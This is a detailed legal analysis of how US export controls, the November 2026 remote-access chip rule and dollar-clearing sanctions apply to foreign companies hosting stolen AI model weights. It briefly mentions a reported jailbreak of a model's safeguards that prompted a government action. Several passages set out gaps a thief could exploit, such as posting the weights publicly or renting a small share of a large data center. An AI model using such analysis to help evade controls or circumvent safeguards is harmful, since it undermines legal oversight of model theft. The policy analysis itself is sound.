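A hosting company that receives the file after the theft has not necessarily exported anything. General Prohibition Ten is the provision most likely to apply to it. Under that provision, BIS forbids anyone to sell, transfer, finance, buy, conceal, store, use, transport or "otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with that item. No license exception applies.

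These verbs fit a host well. A company that keeps the weights on its disks is storing them, and one that runs the model for paying customers is using them. A company that rents servers to the thief may be storing or servicing the weights, depending on how much it does. Financing is also on the list, so a lender that knowingly financed the operation could be liable.

However, the host must know of a violation of export control law, and theft by itself is not one. Suppose a private hacker in China who appears on no US list copies an American model to a server in Malaysia and rents more servers there to sell access to it. He needed no license to send the file, because the weights are EAR99, Malaysia is not under embargo, and no listed party is involved. No export violation therefore occurred in connection with the file. Even if the Malaysian host knows the weights were stolen, keeping them does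 not violate General Prohibition Ten.

If the thief is instead a company whose Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the first transfer required a license. The host then violates General Prohibition Ten if it stores the file knowing that the listed company stole it. Knowing only that the model was stolen is not enough, because the violation depends on who stole it. Investigators may take months to attribute a break-in and may keep their evidence classified, and in the meantime the host can plausibly claim ignorance. Since awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, a public and well-supported attribution by US agencies would weaken that claim.

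A lawful copy can also lead to a violation later. If the Malaysian host sent the weights to a company whose Entity List entry covers all items, it would need a license for that reexport. If the host stored the file knowing that the thief planned such a delivery, General Prohibition Ten could apply before the delivery, because it covers intended violations.

BIS could presume a violation in its guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips because the chips' classification required a license. It has no comparable license requirement for model weights, so it lacks that basis for presuming a violation involving them.

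Between May 15, 2025, and November 18, 2026, ECCN 4E091 was still in the EAR and its compliance date had passed. If a large closed-weight model was stolen in that period, BIS could argue that its export broke the rules as written and that a host storing the file today knows of that violation. The host would answer that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the requirement, and BIS would have trouble persuading a court to penalize a foreign company over such a violation.

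### If the thief publishes the weights

The EAR do not apply to published information and software. Under Part 734, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats unclassified technology or software as published once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by being posted on a website open to the public.

A thief could post the stolen weights on such a site, and hosts around the world could then download them and claim the exclusion. The definition does not mention who posted the material or whether that person had the right to. On a literal reading, the weights stop being subject to the EAR when they go online. General Prohibition Ten covers only items subject to the EAR, so it would no longer apply to a host that stored the weights, even one that knew how they had become public.

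BIS could answer that a thief cannot make a file available "without restrictions" because the developer still owns the trade secrets and may hold copyright, so anyone who passes the file on risks a lawsuit. But the rule's examples concern how the public gets access, and none refers to ownership.

The exceptions to the exclusion for published material also favor the host. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do computer files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm frame or receiver, even if they are posted online. BIS added the firearm exception in 2020. It has written no such exception for model weights, which suggests that the exclusion covers published weights.

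Selling access to a model does not publish it, so a host that keeps the weights on its own servers and sends customers only the model's answers cannot claim the exclusion on that basis. Publishing the weights does not excuse earlier violations, so a thief who needed a license for the original export could still face prosecution for it.

### What the old control would have changed

If ECCN 4E091 were in force, exporting a closed-weight model above the threshold would require a license for every destination. Hackers would not have a license and would be unlikely to meet the terms of the exception for favored countries. Their first transmission abroad would therefore be a violation whether they were soldiers, civilian spies or freelancers, so BIS would not have to prove who the thief was. A host that knew the model was stolen and was one of the large models the entry covered would know nearly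 everything General Prohibition Ten requires.

The control would also have helped with altered copies, because the stolen weights would have counted as controlled content for most destinations and made up almost all of the value of a lightly retrained model. The FDPR would have covered models that US developers train abroad.

The control on model weights would not have solved the publication problem, because BIS exempted open weights and did not explain in the entry how a closed model's status would be affected if a thief posted its weights. It also would not have covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable. BIS would still have needed to find the file on a foreign server and show that the host knew what it was.

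This effect on hosts is the main argument for restoring a weights control. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy in order to limit the models they can train. A stolen model gives its holder the result of a training run without the chips. BIS requires a license to send those chips to China, but in many cases it does not require one to send the weights they produced. A published requirement would also give cautious hosts a clear reason to refuse a suspicious customer.

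The burden would fall mostly on companies that follow the rules. A US developer that wanted to serve customers from a data center in Brazil would need permission to put its own weights there, while a thief would ignore the requirement. A fixed threshold for training operations also becomes less accurate as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. It can then miss some of the most dangerous models and cover others that no longer matter. The control also protects little if open-weight models match the closed ones.

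BIS's legal authority is less of an obstacle here than for the November rule. WilmerHale questions whether BIS may regulate remote computing as a service, since BIS earlier advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user. A control on weights would apply to the transfer of a file, which is much closer to what export law has traditionally covered.

Many of the objections to ECCN 4E091 concern its breadth. BIS could write a narrower entry that requires a license only for transfers the developer neither makes nor permits. An unlicensed transfer of stolen weights would then be a violation that could trigger General Prohibition Ten, and the entry would not slow a developer's own expansion abroad. BIS would also need to add an exception to the publication rule, as it did for firearm files, or a thief could get around the new entry by posting the weights online. Morrison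 Foerster reports that the comment period on the November rule runs until January 19, 2027, so developers can formally ask for such a change.

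## Why answering remote users is not an export of the weights

A Malaysian host can make money from a stolen model without sending the weights to anyone, because its customers pay for answers. If each answer counted as a reexport of the weights, BIS could require a license for the whole business. BIS has held since 2009 that selling computing over the internet is a service and that the seller exports nothing by providing it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a different position against one company, Anthropic, for 18 days.

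### One request

Suppose a customer in Jakarta asks the stolen model a question through an app. The app sends the prompt to the data center in Malaysia, where software splits it into tokens. The chips run calculations on those tokens using the weights, which are stored in the servers' memory. The model produces its reply one token at a time, and the host sends the finished text back to Jakarta.

Only the prompt and the reply cross the border. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each is a one-terabyte file, while a 500-word answer is about three kilobytes. The host could send 300 million such answers before transmitting as much data as the file contains, and its customers still could not run the model themselves.

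When a host in Malaysia answers a user in Indonesia, the weights stay in Malaysia, so the host has not reexported them in the ordinary sense. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would therefore have to show that the answer "releases" the weights. BIS treats technology as released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when people exchange the technology with a foreign person orally or in writing. A remote user sees the model's answers but cannot read the weights from them. The user could train another model on many of these answers, but this process, called distillation, copies some of the model's ability without copying the weights.

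If the host gives the customer a password to the server's storage instead of a login for the app, that is an export, because he could then open or download the weights file himself.

### The cloud opinions

BIS explained its view in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. In October 2008 a company asked about cloud computing, in which customers run programs on a provider's pooled machines. BIS answered in January 2009 that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider does not have to ask about customers' nationality. If a customer sends stored data or results abroad, the provider is not the exporter merely because its machines held or produced them.

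Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains that a US cloud provider is generally not the exporter of data that users place on its servers. In its January 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a provider did not need a deemed-export license for the foreign administrators on its staff who maintained its systems.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) covers the case closest to a hosted model. The applicant described an online store whose customers used an application's full functions on a server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even where foreign government users ran encryption programs that BIS restricts for such users. It also found that no reexport would occur if a company lawfully exported the software to set up a storefront abroad and foreign officials then used it there. DeButts (2014) wrote that the opinion completed the explanation of how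 providers could serve users abroad without triggering export authorization requirements.

A host's lawyers would rely heavily on the 2014 opinion, although none of the three companies had asked about stolen software. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The provider in that case could not see what its customers were running, but a host that sells access to a stolen model chose the model. Still, BIS based its conclusions on what the provider sends to the user, which the theft does not change.

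In its 2014 opinion, BIS wrote that there "may be export of technology" in the storefront case but did not explain when. Because BIS placed weights in a technology category in 2025, its lawyers could use that phrase to argue that answering remote users is an export. They would still have to identify some technology that reached the customer.

### Exceptions

A model's answer can itself be controlled technology. If the customer in Jakarta asks how to etch an advanced chip and the model replies with confidential process instructions, sending that text may require a license, whatever the status of the weights. BIS would first have to show that the text is subject to the EAR, which do not cover information that is already public. Showing this would be easier if the model reproduced a US company's internal manual than if it worked out a method on a server in Malaysia. The license requirement would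 apply to particular answers, not to most of the host's business.

BIS also treats help with weapons differently. It warned in 2009 that a US person needs a license for any service that he knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, even if the service involves no item subject to the EAR. This restriction would not bind the Malaysian host, which is a foreign company, but it would bind an American engineer who worked there. In 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS advised that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another Group D:5 country. That guidance concerns training, so it has little effect on a host that only answers questions.

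Conditions on the hardware can restrict remote users too. Some computers left the United States under a license exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even over a network. BIS said in 2009 that the bar still applied when the owner used such a computer to provide a service not subject to the EAR. It then stopped applying the bar to cloud systems that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which user was on which computer. BIS returned to conditions on hardware in the chip rule of November 2026.

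Sanctions law covers services more broadly than export controls do. Export Law Blog criticized the 2014 opinion for not addressing OFAC, since a US cloud provider with a user in Iran might export no software in BIS's view and still export a service to Iran in violation of OFAC's rules. A foreign host generally risks such a violation only if a US person, a dollar payment or some other US connection is involved.

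### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public after blocking it from cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic needed a license before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

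Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. It believed the government had acted because of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and called the action disproportionate. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites other reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might distill it. That account had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

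On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The second letter included no such exemption for Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30.

The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, published by Mondaq (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to tell a person that particular exports need a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

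Mayer Brown found several parts of this theory new:

- **The controlled item.** BIS had controlled model weights on paper in ECCN 4E091, but the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not identify that item.
- **Access as a release.** Lutnick's letter treated use of the models through an API, the channel by which customers' programs send requests to a model, as a release. The three cloud opinions point the other way and were still on BIS's website.
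- **The worldwide scope.** Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, also called the controls unprecedented. Hoefer asked whether the export was supposed to be the weights, the act of inference, or the model's capability.

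The government has a stronger case that the models are dangerous than that answering remote users counts as an export. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Hoefer added that a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread, so officials may reasonably act before they have proof. Neither argument is a reason to think that a model is released when it answers a user.

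Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. When Commerce lifted the restrictions, little remained for a judge to block. Commerce also had not withdrawn the cloud opinions, so the episode is weak evidence that the law has changed.

### What the June theory would mean for a foreign host

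If Commerce's reading were correct, it would also apply to a stolen copy, because a US-origin copy remains subject to the EAR abroad. The table compares the two readings for the Malaysian host.

| What the host does | Under the cloud opinions | Under the June theory |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a customer in Indonesia | A service | A reexport of the model |
| Answers a customer in Malaysia | A service | An in-country transfer |
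| Sends the weights file to Indonesia | A reexport of the file | A reexport of the file |

The letter imposed its license requirement only on Anthropic, so a host that had never received such a letter could still answer most customers' queries without a license.

BIS can send a foreign company its own letter, but it has to find the company first, and the host can ignore the letter with less risk than Anthropic could. Anthropic is an American company with American staff and customers, and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A small host in Malaysia may have nothing in the United States that a court could seize.

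BIS would need a published control to bind hosts it has not identified. Mayer Brown suggests ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Combined with the June theory, such a control could make every unlicensed answer to a foreign customer a violation. BIS would not have to prove who stole the model or when. A host that had obtained the file before the control took effect would still be liable for the answers it sold afterward. General Prohibition Ten could then apply to lenders and contractors who knowingly kept the service running.

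Treating answers as exports of the weights would also burden lawful companies. US developers would need to know their users' nationalities, or hold a license covering those users, before answering any question. Anthropic could not do this at short notice, so it shut the models down. A BIS control that applied only to copies the developer had not authorized would avoid much of this burden, but BIS's lawyers would still have to persuade a court that an answer releases the weights.

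### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the matter by giving BIS direct power over remote access. The House version of the *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, would do so by amending the Export Control Reform Act. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item under US export jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition covers only uses that the Secretary of Commerce determines could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

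Under the bill, BIS would have to write a rule before any license was required, and the Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed. BIS could then regulate both the user and the company that provides the access, and penalize violations. It could also bar a violator from remotely accessing controlled items or giving others access to them, much as it can now bar a company from exporting. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS could bring cases against foreign companies as well as American ones.

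The bill that the House passed in 2024 covered remote access only to items on the Commerce Control List. Stolen weights have no entry on the list today, so that version would not cover them. The 2026 version covers any item under US export jurisdiction, so BIS could restrict remote access to the weights as well as to the chips. If the thief published the weights and they were no longer subject to the EAR, BIS could still restrict remote access to the chips that ran them.

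The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, was responding to concerns that Chinese companies were using offshore data centers to rent chips they could not buy. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed the Senate version, S. 3519. Wise also warned that the bill could disrupt cloud companies, which had built their compliance systems on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export.

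In *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (The Blaze, 2026), information systems professor Vidyanand Choudhary objected that "foreign person" includes people and companies in friendly countries and that "foreign policy" is an elastic standard. The Secretary must inform Congress of planned rules but does not need its approval. Choudhary expected cloud companies to refuse lawful customers out of caution and some of those customers to turn to Chinese suppliers. He wanted Congress to distinguish between transferring weights, renting chips for training and ordinary inference.

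The bill requires a finding of serious risk, which partly addresses this objection, since Baker McKenzie reads the requirement to mean that the bill may not affect every cloud service. But the bill has no list of allies and no threshold for computing power, so its limits would depend on how the Secretary used the authority. The same breadth would help BIS act against the host of a stolen model, which might be in a friendly country and sell only ordinary inference.

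Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS lacks power over remote access today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already claims. BIS issued its November chip rule without waiting for Congress.

### Where the legislation stands

The Senate referred H.R. 2683 to its Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it there in June 2026. Supporters of tighter chip controls have since focused on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The House passed its version, but a Senate motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise.

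Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to add three chip bills to that text. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. Senator David McCormick, a sponsor of S. 3519, backed that language. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the revised bill would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, but Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months.

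Both accounts describe a measure much narrower than H.R. 2683. The measure would help if the thief were a Chinese company that rented chips from the Malaysian host to run the stolen model. If the host ran the model itself and sold answers to customers in Indonesia, the measure as reported would not apply, because no Chinese company would be using the chips.

As of December 4, Congress had not passed the defense bill. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 will lapse then unless Congress enacts one of them first, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

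## The November 2026 license rule for foreign data centers

BIS has held since 2009 that a company renting out computing power exports nothing to its customers. But the chips in its data center are subject to the EAR, and someone had to ship them there. In November 2026 BIS used its authority over the chips to restrict renting. Its interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on November 19 and binds companies while BIS collects comments. A seller now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A host can also need a license for chips it already has.

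### Chinese customers in foreign data centers

The October 2023 rule on chips for Chinese-headquartered companies did not mention renting, so Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in another country. Demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, where companies built data centers to sell computing power to Chinese customers (National Law Review, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced US chips. According to the article, smugglers probably also moved some of those chips on to China, but a company that could rent them had less reason to smuggle.

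The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule's preamble. The rule's summary emphasizes training advanced models, but the preamble also covers running them, which is all a host of a stolen model needs to do.

### What section 744.24 requires

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they are going to a data center that gives, or will give, Group D:5 companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The section covers the chips in ECCN 3A090, computers and other listed equipment containing them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in that ECCN. Because the advanced computing FDPR applies worldwide, the section also covers chips made in Taiwan.

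The data center can be in any country except the United States. Chips installed in a US facility have not left the country, so the section does not cover a Chinese company that rents them there, as the National Law Review points out.

A Singapore company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing counts as a Group D:5 company. The limit applies to the computing power that such companies can use at one data center or across "linked data centers". Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers networked sites that "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". For example, a host might rent Chinese companies 500 Nvidia H200 chips in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand, each with a TPP of 15,832. If the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million and the host is over the limit,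 but neither site reaches the limit if they run independently.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company send a customer 26.9 million TPP in a year without a license, more than twice the threshold. License exceptions generally do not apply under section 744.24. BIS reviews applications case by case and can also tell a company directly that a particular shipment needs a license.

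### Checking the customer's customers

BIS expects a chip seller to ask about the companies that rent from the data center buying its chips, even if it never meets them. The seller must obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether people or companies in Group D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

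Holland & Knight reads the note on these checks as widening the definition of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. A hosting company might therefore have to check who appoints a customer's directors, which a share register will not show. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing contracts for data center capacity may not entitle the host to this information.

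The rule also covers intermediaries. Suppose a Singapore startup with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H200 chips in Malaysia and uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai. BIS would treat the computing power as provided "for" the Shanghai company. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble applies the same reasoning to a customer that helps train a model for a Group D:5 company or provides a model to one.

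A thief could use such an intermediary to sell access to a stolen model. If the Singapore startup ran the model and sold answers to Chinese companies, BIS could argue that the startup was "providing" them with a model. The startup could reply that its customers received text and that the model stayed on the server. BIS's cloud opinions support this distinction, but they concern whether a service is an export, while section 744.24 concerns how someone uses exported chips. BIS therefore has a stronger argument here than if it claimed that each answer exported the weights.

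Hosts do not need a license for computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop, if they report the arrangement to BIS. The exclusion does not cover systems that generate new content, so a host could not use it for a stolen language model.

### Chips already in the data center

A host may have bought its chips lawfully for local customers and later decided to rent them to a Chinese AI company. BIS treats that change of use as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves a server. If the new customer's access takes the host above the threshold, the host must obtain a license itself.

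This duty applies to anyone who possesses the chips, including an operator that played no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception for foreign data centers run by US companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when a sale needs no license, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one. A host that received this notice would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the rule.

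WilmerHale, which doubts BIS's authority over remote computing, points out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act. BIS can answer that it is regulating chips, which are undoubtedly items, and that export controls have always restricted what buyers may do with items. This defense is weakest when the only change is which customer logs in to use the chips.

Hosts already providing Group D:5 companies with more than the permitted amount have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. After that, hosts without a license "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale could not identify the prohibition that these licenses would lift. A host that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not changed how it uses its chips, so it may not have made a transfer. The threat of future restrictions may matter more to such a host than a fine, because BIS could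 cut off its supply of new chips without proving an earlier violation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS has not made clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

### BIS's claim about the 2023 rule

BIS also claims that renting could already violate the October 2023 rule, section 744.23(a)(3). It now states that the words "for an entity" have always covered a Group D:5 company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, meaning one that uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily.

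Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and according to the National Law Review they will probably surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. BIS's earlier guidance also makes the assertions harder to defend. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they needed licenses for chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* summarizes the guidance as saying that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using chips they had installed if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. BIS could reply that renting most of a data center to a Chinese company was never consistent with the EAR, but a host that had relied on the guidance could reasonably say that nobody had told it so.

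The older rule has no minimum size. If BIS's reading is right, a host with ten servers would need a license for chips it bought to serve a Chinese company renting six of the servers. Steptoe asks whether hosts can still offer Chinese customers "bare-metal" servers, each of which one customer rents whole.

### Licenses for Malaysia, the Emirates and others

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the host's customers are. It also covers sales within each country, so a Malaysian company needs a license to sell its used servers to a Malaysian host. BIS can add more countries.

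The exemption for US-headquartered buyers depends on monthly reports to BIS. According to the National Law Review, the seller must report the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, among other details. For other buyers, BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A Malaysian host's supply of chips will therefore depend partly on Malaysia's government.

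The United Arab Emirates is not among the five countries but has its own license requirement. According to Steptoe, BIS presumes it will approve many applications for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, but this presumption does not cover the Emirates. An Emirati host that BIS has not preapproved therefore needs a license and cannot count on getting one.

### What the threshold lets through

A chip's TPP is the number of multiply-accumulate steps it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by two and by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Each step is one multiplication and one addition. An H200's TPP of 15,832 corresponds to about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers. A server with eight H200s has a total TPP of 126,656, roughly 1 percent of the limit.

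The eight chips also have about 1.1 terabytes of memory between them, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a single server with a little room left for users' conversations. A model five times as large would fit on five servers.

| H200 servers available to Group D:5 companies | Aggregate TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126,656 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 633,280 | 5.3% |
| 94 | 11,905,664 | 99.2% |
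| 95 | 12,032,320 | 100.3% |

How many people one server can support depends on the model's design and the length of its answers. If a server produces 2,000 tokens a second across all users and a 500-word answer takes 700 tokens, it could write about 247,000 answers a day at full load. If it were busy a third of the time and each user asked ten questions a day, it would serve about 8,000 people. At that rate, 94 servers would serve about 770,000 people and stay under the limit. A model that writes long hidden reasoning before it answers might use ten times as many tokens, which would reduce the total to about 77,000.

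Training a model takes far more computing power than running one. A Chinese company can use up to 757 H200s and stay under the threshold. At about 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would have to run nonstop for more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the cutoff in BIS's old control on model weights. Section 744.24 can therefore slow a company that wants to train a model that large, but a company that has stolen one needs only a small fraction of the permitted chips to run it.

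The company might not need a foreign host. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised how it reviews exports of some advanced chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Steptoe reports that BIS considers applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed. The H200 falls below the TPP limit. If its application succeeded, the company could run the stolen model in China.

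### What BIS does not ask

The license requirement depends on whose chips they are, where they are going, who uses them and how much computing power is involved, but not on whether the model running on them is stolen. In the preamble, BIS lists "algorithmic theft" among the activities that advanced models could support, but it does not make such theft a condition for needing a license.

The table applies the rule to a Malaysian host that already has its H200 servers, has no Chinese parent and serves no other Group D:5 companies. It omits controls on listed buyers and military intelligence, which apply separately.

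| What happens | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half of the data center? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese thief rents 40 of 100 servers | No | No |
| A Chinese thief rents 6 of 10 servers | No | Yes |
| A Chinese thief rents 100 of 300 servers | Yes | No |
| The host runs the stolen model on 200 servers for customers in Indonesia | No Group D:5 access | No Group D:5 user |

In the first case, the thief can run a copy of the model on each of its 40 servers without a license under either rule. A large host with many customers therefore suits the thief better than a small one, because the thief can rent plenty of computing power while using a minor share of the data center. In the second case, a license is needed only if BIS is right about the 2023 rule. In the fourth, neither rule applies, however many servers the host uses, because no Group D:5 company has access to them.

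The rule may still help investigators. If a Norwegian host asks a supplier for more chips, the supplier must ask about the host's customers, and the answers could reveal a suspicious one. BIS could also license Malaysian hosts on the condition that they don't run models without the developer's permission. That would require no new control on weights, but it would bind only hosts that applied for a license.

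### Megaspeed and enforcement

BIS released the rule during a scandal over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, says the scandal involved an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, which the US government had reportedly wanted to put on an export blacklist. Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive days before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive.

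The espionage claim remains an allegation, and the timing does not prove that the affair led to the rule. But the affair shows why BIS might want sellers to look beyond the buyer's name. Even a company as large as Nvidia can face questions about who is behind a customer, and a small distributor has fewer staff to investigate.

Companies do most of that checking under the new rule, but BIS must still review the license applications, read the monthly reports and investigate hosts in countries where it has no police powers. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about whether BIS can do this. BIS also did not write the rule it must enforce. Its press release describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this as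 a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

Host governments could make up for some of what BIS lacks. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Those figures would help officials find an undeclared data center but would not show which model a declared one was running. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status under US export rules, and that foreign companies involved could be put on the Entity List.

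Early responses from lawyers concern costs and contracts more than stolen models. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Group D:5 companies from the rest, and it lists the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as subjects for comment. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises owners and lenders of foreign data centers to review their customers' ownership, even in allied countries. US operators abroad face further uncertainty because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the President has spoken of restricting their foreign data centers without explaining how.

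## Dollar clearing and penalties on foreign banks

A Malaysian host that runs a stolen model only for customers in Indonesia falls outside the November chip rule, but if it charges in dollars, most payments will pass through a bank in New York. US authorities have used such transfers as grounds to penalize foreign banks. The largest penalty was against the French bank BNP Paribas, which agreed in 2014 to pay $8.97 billion.

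### One payment through New York

Suppose an Indonesian software company owes the host $50,000 for a month's use of the model. Neither company has an account in the United States.

1. The software company tells its bank in Jakarta to pay, and the bank deducts $50,000 from the company's account.
2. The Jakarta bank keeps its own dollars in a correspondent account at a New York bank. It sends that bank an instruction over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments.
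3. The New York bank deducts $50,000 from the Jakarta bank's account and passes it to a second New York bank, where the host's bank keeps its dollars. The two New York banks often settle through CHIPS, a private clearing system that handled about $1.6 trillion a day at the time of the BNP case, according to PYMNTS.
4. The second New York bank credits the host's bank in Kuala Lumpur, which credits the host.

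US jurisdiction over a dollar payment begins when the payment instruction reaches the first New York bank, because until then nobody in the United States has taken part. That bank is a US person and may not process a payment that sanctions forbid. If the customer and the host both had dollar accounts at the same Malaysian bank, that bank could move the money on its own books without involving a US bank.

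The instruction to New York does not always name the two companies. In a "cover payment", the Jakarta bank could send the details directly to Kuala Lumpur and send New York only an instruction to transfer money between banks. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with BNP describes how several BNP offices tended to use this less transparent format for sanctioned clients and a more transparent one for other clients.

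### How a foreign bank breaks US law

Like Toll Holdings, the Australian freight company, a foreign bank can be liable for causing a US bank to break sanctions. Clearing a payment is a service, and US banks may not export services to an embargoed country. If a Geneva bank removes a Sudanese client's name from a payment, the New York bank that clears it unknowingly exports a financial service to Sudan. The Geneva bank has caused that export, and doing so willfully is a crime under IEEPA. OFAC called the New York banks in the BNP case "unwitting", but their lack of knowledge was not a defense for BNP.

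OFAC also relied on the theory that money in which the Cuban or Sudanese government has an interest becomes subject to US sanctions when it enters the United States, even if it stays for only a few seconds.

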